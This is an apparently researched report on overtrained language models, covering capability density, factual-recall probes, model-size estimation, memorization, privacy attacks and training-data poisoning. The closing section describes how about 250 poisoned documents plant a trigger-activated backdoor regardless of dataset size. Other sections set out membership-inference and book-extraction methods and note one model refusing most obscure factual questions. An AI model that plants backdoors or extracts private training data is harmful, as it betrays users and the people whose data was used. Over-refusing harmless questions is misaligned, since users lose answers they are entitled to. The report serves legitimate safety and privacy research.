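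The shortage constrains large models far more than small ones. To train DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 400 tokens per total parameter, DeepSeek would have needed 640 trillion tokens, over 19 times the 33 trillion it used. Those 33 trillion tokens are enough to reach that ratio only for models of up to about 80 billion parameters.

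## How much capability fits into a given number of parameters?

Small overtrained models can now do things that took far larger models a few years ago. A developer deciding which models need a full safety evaluation, or a regulator who wants to exempt small models, might use parameter count as a rough guide to capability, but they would have to recalibrate it every year. The adjustment would also differ by ability, because models of a given size have become much better at mathematics, programming and exam questions but have hardly improved at recalling obscure facts.

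### Capability density

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the first of these trends using capability density, which is a model's effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. For example, a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

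To get the reference curve, Xiao and colleagues trained six small models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens per parameter. They measured each model's loss on worked answers to benchmark questions, instead of on ordinary text, and fitted it with the Chinchilla loss law without the constant E:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

Models this small mostly score no better than chance on hard benchmarks. A separate curve, fitted with the help of larger and better-trained models, therefore converts the loss into a score:

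S = c/(1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

The constants c, d, γ and l set the range, steepness and midpoint of the curve. To find another model's effective size, the researchers take its score, work backwards through the second formula to a loss, set D to 1 trillion tokens in the first formula and solve for N:

effective size = ((L − b/D^β)/a)^(−1/α)

They applied this to 29 open-weight models, tested before post-training, on five benchmarks of general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Meta's first LLaMA models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and the Chinese MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density among released models doubled about every 3.3 months. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and reports a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's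 news item *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

The rate depends on the benchmarks and the reference models, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. On MMLU alone, their slopes imply that density doubled every 144 days before ChatGPT's release and every 95 days afterwards. All the reference models have fewer than a billion parameters, so an effective size of 27 billion for Gemma-2-9B is a long extrapolation. The trend line is also fitted only to models that set a density record. A rising line will tend to fit these well because records never fall, and it describes the best small models rather than typical ones.

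Progress looks slower when measured by price. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given benchmark score from April 2024 to late 2025. Among the best-value models, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To isolate technical progress, they looked only at open-weight models, which any company can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a roughly threefold yearly improvement, which they attribute to better algorithms. Their measure counts every token a model uses, including its reasoning, so a model that reaches the same score with half the parameters but twice as many tokens is no cheaper to use, even though it has twice the capability density.

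### How much of the growth overtraining explains

Capability density doesn't adjust for how much text a model was trained on. The reference curve assumes 1 trillion training tokens, so a developer can raise a model's density by training it on more. The refitted Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of the effect for an 8-billion-parameter model that otherwise follows the reference recipe. Its density is 1 by definition when it is trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training it on 15 trillion cuts the part of its loss due to limited data from 0.085 to 0.032. A reference model would then need about 23 billion parameters to match it, which gives a density of 2.9. Unlimited text would raise the density only to about 7.

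Actual densities rose more than thirtyfold between the first LLaMA models and the best small models of 2024. Epoch AI reported that tokens per active parameter grew by a factor of 3.1 a year. If the training text for the 8-billion-parameter model grows at that rate, the model's density rises by a factor of 1.7 in the first year and 1.5 in the second, compared with 11 a year under the densing law. This suggests that overtraining accounts for a small part of the trend, although the estimate applies a loss law fitted to models from 2022 to benchmark scores in later ones.

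Llama 3.1 405B trained on so much text that the same law predicts a lower loss for it than a model of any size could reach with the reference amount of 1 trillion tokens. By the definition, its effective size would be infinite. Xiao and colleagues use their own constants and get a finite density for it, but the example shows that the reference amount matters a lot for large models.

Xiao and colleagues credit the growth in density mainly to more and better training data, but don't say how much each contributed. Of the several models they examined that were made by pruning (removing parts of a larger model) or distillation, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than the model it came from. They suggest that the others didn't get enough training after compression. Some of the growth may not be real progress, because many developers add instruction data to pretraining, and some of it resembles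 the benchmark questions, which inflates the scores. The researchers left that problem to future work.

### Facts that a model has to store

A model can learn a general method for solving equations, and a better training recipe may fit that method into fewer parameters. But a model has to store the year a provincial museum opened, because no general method can produce it. If the museum could have opened in any of 500 years, storing the year takes about 9 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 500). Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this difference between methods and facts to test whether the densing law extends to factual knowledge.

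The probes are 1,400 short questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many are about the founding years of institutions or towns. Another 345 name a computer scientist, and the model has to give the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li sorted the questions with a ladder of six models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For instance, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The final tier holds questions that none of the six could answer. A model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers, excluding 89 questions that turned out to be ambiguous or wrong.

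In the revised version of a paper Li first posted in April 2026, model size alone accounts for 91 percent of the variation in scores among 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points to the score.

To look for progress over time, Li used 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and fitted

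accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × log₁₀(N) + β₂ × months

where β₂ is the monthly gain at a fixed size. The fitted β₁ is 0.149, so doubling a model's size adds 0.149 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.045, to its accuracy. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, models of a fixed size would gain that much every 3.5 months, which Li calculates as 0.0129 a month. The observed gain was 0.0013, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. Over a year, that is less than 2 percentage points instead of 15.

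Ordinary benchmarks behave differently. Li applied the same method to scores that developers had published for smaller groups of open-weight models:

| Benchmark | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.82 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |

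MMLU scores rose even though the test requires a good deal of knowledge. Most of that knowledge is textbook material that appears often in training text, so even a small model can learn it. The contrast is therefore more between obscure facts and everything else than between facts and reasoning. Tuning to benchmarks would also raise scores, and these figures can't separate it from real improvement.

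The flat trend held up in an independent check. In *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis from Li's first version with separate baselines for each developer and each model family, without the reasoning variants, and under different scoring rules. The monthly change never exceeded 0.004 in either direction. They dispute Li's claim that the flat trend falsifies the densing law, because Xiao and colleagues hadn't meant the law to cover factual recall.

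Open-weight models also became much more overtrained over these years. If the extra text had greatly improved their recall of obscure facts, scores at a fixed size should have risen. Based on Li's slope, a 65-billion-parameter overtrained model would score about 7 points lower on the probes than a 190-billion-parameter compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss. Two models with equal loss on ordinary text can therefore differ in how much they know.

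### Two bits per parameter

Laboratory experiments help explain why the number of facts a model knows depends so much on its size. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024; Yuanzhi Li, not the author of the probes) measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. They invented people with random names, birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers, turned these facts into short biographies, and trained models only on the biographies. Because the facts were random, they could calculate exactly how much information the facts contained. A birth date, for example, was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits. With a million people, a whole biography, including the name, contains roughly 55 bits.

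Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of many sizes and shapes could store about 2 bits per parameter, provided that each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. By that measure, the million biographies in their study fit into a model with under 30 million parameters. The models could also answer questions about the stored facts, not just repeat the text. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

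When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Overtraining can help by increasing the number of appearances. A fact that comes up once in every 10 billion tokens appears 100 times in a run of 1 trillion tokens and 1,500 times in a run of 15 trillion. Overtraining can bring a small model up to about 2 bits per parameter, but more training doesn't increase its capacity beyond that. A larger model has a higher total limit because it has more parameters.

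Real training text contains much that isn't worth remembering. When seven of every eight training tokens came from useless biographies, a model's capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold if each fact appeared 100 times in training, but only by a factor of 1.3 if each appeared 1,000 times. Marking the useful texts with a special token at the start, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss at 100 appearances to twofold. A real 7-billion-parameter model may store far less knowledge than its theoretical limit, and how much less depends on how the developer selects and repeats the data.

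In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters seems to matter more for storing facts than the active number. Allen-Zhu and Li tested such models with 32 experts, which used only 8.8 percent of their parameters for each token, and found that their capacity per total parameter was only 1.3 times lower than that of dense models. Among the released mixture-of-experts models on Bojie Li's probes, total size explains 67 percent of the variation in scores and active size 41 percent. Sturb and LawrenceC think this contrast exaggerates the difference, because the models' active sizes fall in a narrow range. In the first version of the data, the typical error in predicting a model's size was only 13 percent larger for active parameters than for total parameters. Still, both the experiment and the probe results suggest that a mixture-of-experts model with few active parameters can store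 many more facts than a dense model that uses the same compute per token.

### Knowledge needs parameters, code needs data

If facts take up space in a model and skills can be compressed, the best balance between model size and training text should depend on what the developer wants the model to do. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*. They trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations. At each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss on correct answers to knowledge questions, and did the same for programming tasks.

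The models that did best on knowledge questions were larger and trained on less text than the general optimum, while those that did best on programming were smaller and trained on more. The pattern held on a second group of test datasets set aside to check it. A model that is overtrained by the usual standard may therefore be close to the best design for code but too small for the best factual recall.

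The training mix could have caused this, because 58 percent of it was rich in facts and only 20 percent was code, so the team varied the share of each at the smallest budget. More code raised the best model size for code, and more factual text raised it for knowledge. Knowledge still needed more parameters than code when the shares were equal. The best model sizes for the two were equal only when the mix contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual text. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress than code, in line with Li's argument.

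This is indirect evidence about reasoning in general, because the team used code as a stand-in for reasoning, which is hard to define. Mathematical proof or planning might scale differently. The preference for larger models on knowledge questions was strongest at low compute budgets, and the largest budget tested was less than 1/3,000 of 10^25 operations.

### Estimating the size of a closed model

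If the number of obscure facts a model can recall depends mostly on its size, an outsider can turn the relationship around. Li gives the questions to a closed model through its ordinary paid interface, calculates its accuracy A, and reads the size from the line fitted to open-weight models:

estimated size = 10^((A − β)/α)

where α is the gain for each tenfold increase in size and β is the line's intercept. To test the method, Li left out each of the 93 open-weight models in turn and predicted its size from the other 92. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72 percent were within a factor of two. Some errors were much larger. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model came out at about 490 billion, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at about 18 billion.

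The estimates for closed models are less certain still. In the first version of the work, Li estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that the code replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the paper's text. This raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly more often, and so flattened the line that Li extended to larger models. They also found 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they present as evidence that the method is unstable, not as a better estimate. Li replied that other reasonable scoring choices gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and agreed that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

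The revised version gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with a 90 percent range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Even this range is probably too narrow, because very few of the open-weight models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more.

Refusals are another source of error, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which on Li's line would correspond to a model about 22 times smaller. But Sonnet 4 refused 85 percent of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15 percent for its predecessor. For models with cautious post-training, the size estimate is at best a lower bound.

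*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates only lower bounds on model size. The method tests how well a model predicts the next word in famous books such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which almost every large training set contains, and compares the results with those of 19 dense open-weight models. The bounds held for all 16 mixture-of-experts models in a further test. The method assumes that size affects this kind of recall much more than other factors, including the length of training. Overtraining makes that assumption less reliable, because a small model trained for longer may process the same passages more often and look larger than it is.

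These methods may be good enough to distinguish a model with tens of billions of parameters from one with trillions. But they don't reveal the number of training tokens, and a threefold error in the parameter count alone changes the estimated ratio of tokens to parameters threefold.

### Hazardous knowledge and false statements

A small overtrained model may reason well and still lack many facts, so its potential for misuse probably depends on the task. Finding and exploiting a software flaw depends largely on programming skill, which benefits from more training text and has improved quickly in models of a given size. A larger model may have an advantage on tasks that require rarely published details of chemistry or biology. This is an inference from studies of harmless material. Li's questions cover founding years, places and computer scientists, and Roberts and colleagues used ordinary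 knowledge questions and programming tasks. Neither study measured how much hazardous knowledge small models have.

A dangerous fact isn't necessarily obscure, either. Li found that whether a model learns a fact depends roughly on how often the fact appears in text. For 78 places and institutions, views of their English Wikipedia pages strongly predicted whether models could answer the questions about them. A small model may well have learned a hazardous fact that thousands of web pages repeat. A developer who removes such pages from the training data might keep a large model from learning it, so here too, size alone is a poor guide to which facts a model has learned.

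Longer reasoning does little to make up for missing facts. Across the 30 models Li tested, extended reasoning raised scores by only 2.3 points on average, with no benefit in the most obscure tier. Giving a model documents to consult is more promising, because it then has to understand facts but not remember them. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes this to an extreme by training models on anonymized text so that they learn hardly any facts. In one factual test, an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 34.7 percent of the questions from memory, while its counterpart trained on anonymized text answered only 3.9 percent. When questions came with a supporting passage, however, the models trained on anonymized text were better at judging how likely their answers were to be right.

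Much of what a large model knows comes from public text, so a small model with a search tool can look up a good part of what it lacks. This weakens any safety argument based on what a small model hasn't memorized. Search doesn't close the gap entirely, because someone has to know what to look for and the source has to be accessible. But a test of a small model's hazardous knowledge, if run without document access, may seriously underestimate what a user could do with the model.

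Missing knowledge can also lead to false statements, though a model's size doesn't determine whether it does. Li looked at the questions that models failed in the three most obscure tiers and counted how often they gave a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. For Google's smaller Gemma models, 89 to 97 percent of the failures were wrong answers. For the small versions of GPT-5, the figure was 3 to 4 percent, while GPT-4.1, which Li estimates is far larger, almost never admitted ignorance. A small model will lack the answer more often, but post-training can teach it to admit that it doesn't know.

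## How does the ratio of data to parameters affect memorization, privacy and poisoning?

A small model has limited storage, so it can hold fewer obscure facts and less private or copyrighted text. Overtraining also spreads that storage over more text, so on average an overtrained model can hold far less about each passage than a compute-optimal model of the same ability. Particular passages can differ widely from that average. For example, a model can retain a text that appears dozens of times in the training data even when it retains almost none of the other text. The success of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in the training data to change a model's behavior, also seems to depend much more on the number of planted documents than on the amount of clean text.

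### Extraction, membership and unintended memorization

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) counts a passage as memorized if the model's parameters encode it in a way that gives it a very high probability. Researchers test this directly through verbatim extraction, commonly by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Since models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, researchers can also multiply the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens to get the chance of an exact match. Even if the model gave each correct token a probability of 90 percent, that chance would be only about 0.5 percent.

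In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine only whether a text was in the training data. In the simplest attack, the attacker measures the model's loss on the text and guesses that it was if the loss is below some cutoff, because models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better. A correct guess can do harm even if the model never repeats a word of the text. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' files, learning that a person's file was among them reveals that the person was a patient there.

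Both tests can mistake good prediction for storage. A model can continue a list of even numbers correctly without ever having processed that list. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore measured unintended memorization, the information a model holds about a specific text beyond what general knowledge of the language provides. In practice they compare the model with a reference model that stands for this general knowledge. If p is the probability the model gives to the text, and p_ref the probability from the reference model, then

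unintended memorization = log₂(1/p_ref) − log₂(1/max(p, p_ref))

Each term is the number of bits needed to encode the text using a model. Suppose the text takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the model under study. The model under study holds 50 bits of information about this particular text. If it predicts the text no better than the reference model, the result is zero.

### How many bits there are for each token

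To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each token was drawn uniformly from 2,048 options, so it carried 11 bits, and a sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. As the dataset grew, the amount a model stored rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found a lower figure, 2 bits per parameter, for facts in invented biographies, but in both studies storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

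The 3.6 bits are a maximum that models reach by training on the same data many times. Training ran for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, enough for about 500 passes over a dataset of 4 million sequences. One model still ended below its capacity on the largest datasets, and Morris and colleagues expected more passes to bring it closer.

The storage available per training token is the model's capacity divided by the number of tokens, or 3.6 bits divided by the number of tokens per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. That is 0.18 bits per token if it trains on 160 billion tokens, the compute-optimal amount by the usual rule, and about 0.002 bits per token if it trains on 15 trillion.

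At a loss of 1.93, encoding a token takes about 2.8 bits even when using the model's predictions. The 8-billion-parameter model could therefore hold at most about 6 percent of the smaller dataset word for word, and 0.07 percent of the larger one. But 0.07 percent of 15 trillion tokens is still about 10 billion tokens, or 100,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. A real model can't use all its capacity for copies, because it also has to store grammar, facts and skills. Still, a model could contain a lot of copied text even if its average memorization is close to zero.

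By the same arithmetic, with a training budget of 10^25 operations, the overtrained model with 65 billion parameters and 26 trillion training tokens can store 234 billion bits, or 0.009 bits per token. The compute-optimal model with the same budget can store about 1,040 billion bits, and the compute-optimal model with the same loss about 680 billion, both at 0.18 bits per token. The overtrained model can store less than either in total, and a twentieth as much per token.

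Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text. Once a dataset held more information than a model could store, the model began to improve on new text, and its unintended memorization of individual passages fell. When the dataset was large enough, they could extract training passages no more often than passages the model had not been trained on. The few passages they could still extract were easy to predict.

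### Membership inference on the average text

From these runs, Morris and colleagues derived a law for the simple attack based on a loss cutoff. It gives the attack's F1 score, which combines how many of the attack's "yes" guesses are right with how many of the training texts it finds. Here, 0.5 means random guessing. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the law is

F1 = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14)))

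where r is proportional to the size of the dataset divided by the model's capacity. The published formula has this ratio the other way up, but the fitted constants give the published predictions only in the form shown here. As r grows, the σ term goes to zero and F1 to 0.5.

They tested the law by training two larger models on datasets chosen to produce particular scores. The ratios below assume 64 tokens per example, as in their other text experiments.

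| Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed, 1.56 billion parameters | Observed, 124 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The prediction in the middle row is off by up to 9 points, but the direction is clear. The attack is already close to guessing at 7 tokens per parameter, and a compute-optimal model has about 20. Overtraining therefore can't reduce this risk much, because little of it remains at the compute-optimal ratio.

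Better attacks identify more of the texts a model was trained on. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked whether earlier attacks had failed because language models reveal little or because the attacks were weak. They trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a pool of web text. For any text in the pool, they could compare the target model's loss with the losses of models trained with and without that text. This corrects for texts that are easy to predict, which a single loss cutoff for all texts can't do.

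Hayes and colleagues report the attack's success as AUC, the chance that it scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. On models trained for one pass over a compute-optimal amount of text, the AUC was always above 0.5 but never reached 0.7. They had expected roughly the same AUC at every model size, as would happen if the ratio of tokens to parameters alone determined the risk. Instead it rose from 0.592 at 10 million parameters to 0.699 at 85 million, fell to 0.547 at 489 million, and was 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at about a billion. They suggest that small differences between training runs may be part of the reason, or that another rule for choosing the amount of text would give steadier results.

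In another set of runs, which comes closer to testing overtraining, Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million documents, or roughly 3.3 billion tokens. The 10-million-parameter model had about 330 tokens per parameter, and larger models had far fewer. The attack worked better on larger models. This fits the idea that overtrained models expose less about the average text, but size and ratio changed together, so we can't tell from these runs which mattered.

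They also trained a 140-million-parameter model on datasets of different sizes. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million documents, or about 3 tokens per parameter, and was below 0.7 for much smaller and much larger datasets. The largest dataset had about 29 tokens per parameter, so the experiment stops where overtraining begins.

This attack used 128 reference models for each target, so an outsider could hardly repeat it on a commercial model. Its results are better read as an estimated upper limit on what an attack using less compute could achieve.

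### Exposed but not extractable

Hayes and colleagues then checked whether the texts their attack most confidently identified as training data were also the easiest to extract. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 had been in its training data. None of these was extractable in practice. Even for the easiest one, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90 percent chance of getting the exact continuation. They found no correlation between the risk of membership inference and the risk of extraction. Morris and colleagues also had models on which membership inference scored 0.97 but extraction never succeeded.

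A developer who tests a model only for verbatim extraction may therefore miss a privacy leak. The two tests also matter to different people. An author whose novel is in the training data mainly cares whether the model can reproduce it, while a patient may care more about whether anyone can tell that their medical record was used in training.

### Copies, timing and unusual text

These results all describe either texts that appear once or averages over a whole dataset. Hayes and colleagues found that some texts were much more exposed than others. The most exposed tended to be long, contain unusual words, and appear late in training.

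To study memorization, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions into some of the datasets, and chose at random whether each item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Random assignment separates the effect of repetition from the effect of some text being easier to learn.

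The 8-billion-parameter model had about 12 tokens per parameter in the shorter run and 62 in the longer run, which used 500 billion tokens. Both runs contained the same inserted items, but for a given number of copies, the model memorized less in the longer run on nearly every test. The 1-billion-parameter model also memorized less than the 8-billion one when both were trained on 500 billion tokens, an estimated 22 times the compute-optimal amount for the smaller model. Overtraining combines more text with fewer parameters, and each reduced memorization in these runs.

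The protection ends once there are enough copies. The table gives the AUC of the simple loss-based attack on the 8-billion-parameter model after training on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-known books | Biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
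| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The attack does about as well as guessing on a text that appears once, as Morris and colleagues' law predicts. It almost always succeeds when the text appears 64 times, although all the inserted items together made up 0.016 percent of the training text.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the dataset, and they advise developers to dilute sensitive text by training on more data. This works only if the additional data doesn't contain more copies of the text. In their experiment, the number of copies stayed fixed while the dataset grew fivefold, but a developer who collects five times as many web pages will often also collect more copies of a widely quoted passage.

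Relative frequency can't be the whole explanation either. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over the same dataset. Each document's share of the training text stayed the same, but the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

Memorization also depends on when the model sees the data. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters and inserted the sensitive items only during part of each run. When the items appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no sign of memorizing them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive text early in training. Developers who add specialized data at the end, as NVIDIA did with legal text, are adding it when the model retains it best. This is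 harmless for public statutes but might not be for case files that contain names.

Removing exact duplicates doesn't fully solve the problem. Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies. When given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases supplied the person's details more reliably than the model trained on exact copies, at least when there were many versions. Filters for repeated strings and tests for verbatim extraction would both miss such text.

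### Books that a model can reproduce

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest example of a model memorizing complete works despite a low average rate of memorization. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers used for training. For each book, they moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, gave the model the first half and calculated the probability that it would produce the exact second half. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was at least 0.1 percent, which requires the model to assign each correct token a probability of about 87 percent on average. As a check, they ran the test on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and well-known quotations,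 no passage came near the threshold.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 percent of random passages from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Cooper and colleagues got the model to produce a nearly perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from its first few words. By contrast, less than 0.4 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, was extractable from any of the models.

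Two Llama models of nearly the same size allow a rough comparison across ratios. Meta trained the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA of 2023 on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 22 per parameter, and Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion, or more than 200 per parameter. Passages that the model had at least a 50 percent chance of reproducing exactly covered 4 percent of the Harry Potter book for the older model and 43 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. If more text simply diluted each book, the newer model should have retained less.

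This comparison shows that a tenfold increase in tokens per parameter can coincide with far more memorization of a popular book. It doesn't isolate the effect of that ratio, because Meta also changed the data and the training recipe, and nobody outside the company knows how often either model processed the book. The larger dataset probably contained more copies, excerpts and quotations.

Size still makes a large difference when the training text is similar. Llama 3.1 8B had much more training data per parameter than the 70B model, but it memorized far less of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) that larger models reproduce more of their training text and that longer prompts bring out more of it. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter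 model memorized less than a 3-billion-parameter model trained under the same conditions. But Cooper and colleagues note exceptions for particular books. For example, the passages that a 12-billion-parameter model had at least a 50 percent chance of reproducing made up slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than the equivalent passages for Llama 3.1 70B.

Models also tend to reproduce memorized passages reliably. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports a test with about 1,000 prompts and ten outputs for each. For the open model OLMo 3, only 1.8 percent of the prompts led to a long match with the training text in any of the ten outputs, but for those prompts the match appeared in seven of the ten on average. A test with a few hundred random prompts could easily miss most of the passages that a model reproduces almost every time.

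### Reaching a high ratio by repeating text

When developers run out of fresh text, they can reach a high ratio of data to parameters by training on the same text several times. The repetition does little harm to ordinary performance. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), models trained for one to four passes over a limited dataset kept getting better at predicting new text.

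Repeating training data increases the privacy risk. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a compute-optimal dataset, and their membership inference attack on it had an AUC of 0.620. When they trained the same kind of model for two passes over half of that dataset, which kept the total number of training tokens the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. Both models processed 20 tokens per parameter, so models with equal ratios can differ in how much they expose. It is therefore hard to judge this risk from a developer's token count unless the count separates fresh text from repeated text.

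Most datasets also contain accidental repeats. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, with 10 percent of the training tokens coming from repeated documents. They kept that share fixed and varied the mix from many documents repeated a few times to a few documents repeated thousands of times. Loss on new text was highest between these extremes, at 1 to 4 percent above a run without repeats. For the largest model at 20 tokens per parameter, loss peaked at about 155 repeats, where the model did only as well as one trained without repeats using two-thirds of the compute.

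The number of repeats that did the most damage fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to 155 for the largest, nearly in inverse proportion to size. It hardly changed between 5 and 80 tokens per parameter. Extending the trend to a model with 8 billion parameters gives about seven repeats, though such a model would be 23 times the size of the largest one tested.

Chudnovsky and colleagues measured loss on new text and didn't try to extract the repeated documents. But they explain the peak as a trade-off between fitting the repeated material and learning from the rest, and they reproduced the peak in a simple statistical model of this trade-off. Like *Hubble*, they found that larger models respond to fewer copies. On this measure, a model's size matters more than how far it is overtrained.

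Developers repeat data most in post-training, where datasets are small. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model memorized its fine-tuning examples almost perfectly after 16 passes, whether there were 200 or 3,200. Pretraining on trillions of tokens does not protect a few thousand private documents that a company uses in post-training from being memorized.

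### Why more clean text doesn't dilute an attack

Poisoning also depends on how many exposures a model needs to learn something. The attacks that worry researchers most create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they don't include the trigger.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, larger datasets are harder to poison. For a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent is 15 billion tokens, which is more than an outsider could easily plant on the public web.

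In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, half of them on compute-optimal amounts of text, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were designed to create a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger, a behavior the researchers chose because they could measure it before any post-training. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, although the largest model had processed over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

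The main comparison by Souly and colleagues changes model size and the amount of text together. Because larger models learn from fewer examples, this could hide a real effect of diluting the poisoned examples in more text. Runs that keep model size fixed are more relevant to overtrained models. Souly and colleagues also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the compute-optimal amount of text, or about 10 and 40 tokens per parameter. The attack worked about equally well across that fourfold range.

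Fine-tuning gave a similar result. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on poisoned data, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A likely reason is that, if the trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, no clean document teaches the model to respond to it differently. Adding clean text only lengthens the gaps between poisoned documents. Similarly, *Hubble* found that dilution weakened the memorization of texts with few copies, but items with 64 or more copies stayed almost perfectly detectable after 500 billion tokens. This is an analogy, because poisoned documents share a pattern rather than exact wording, but 250 of them is well within the range where dilution made little difference.

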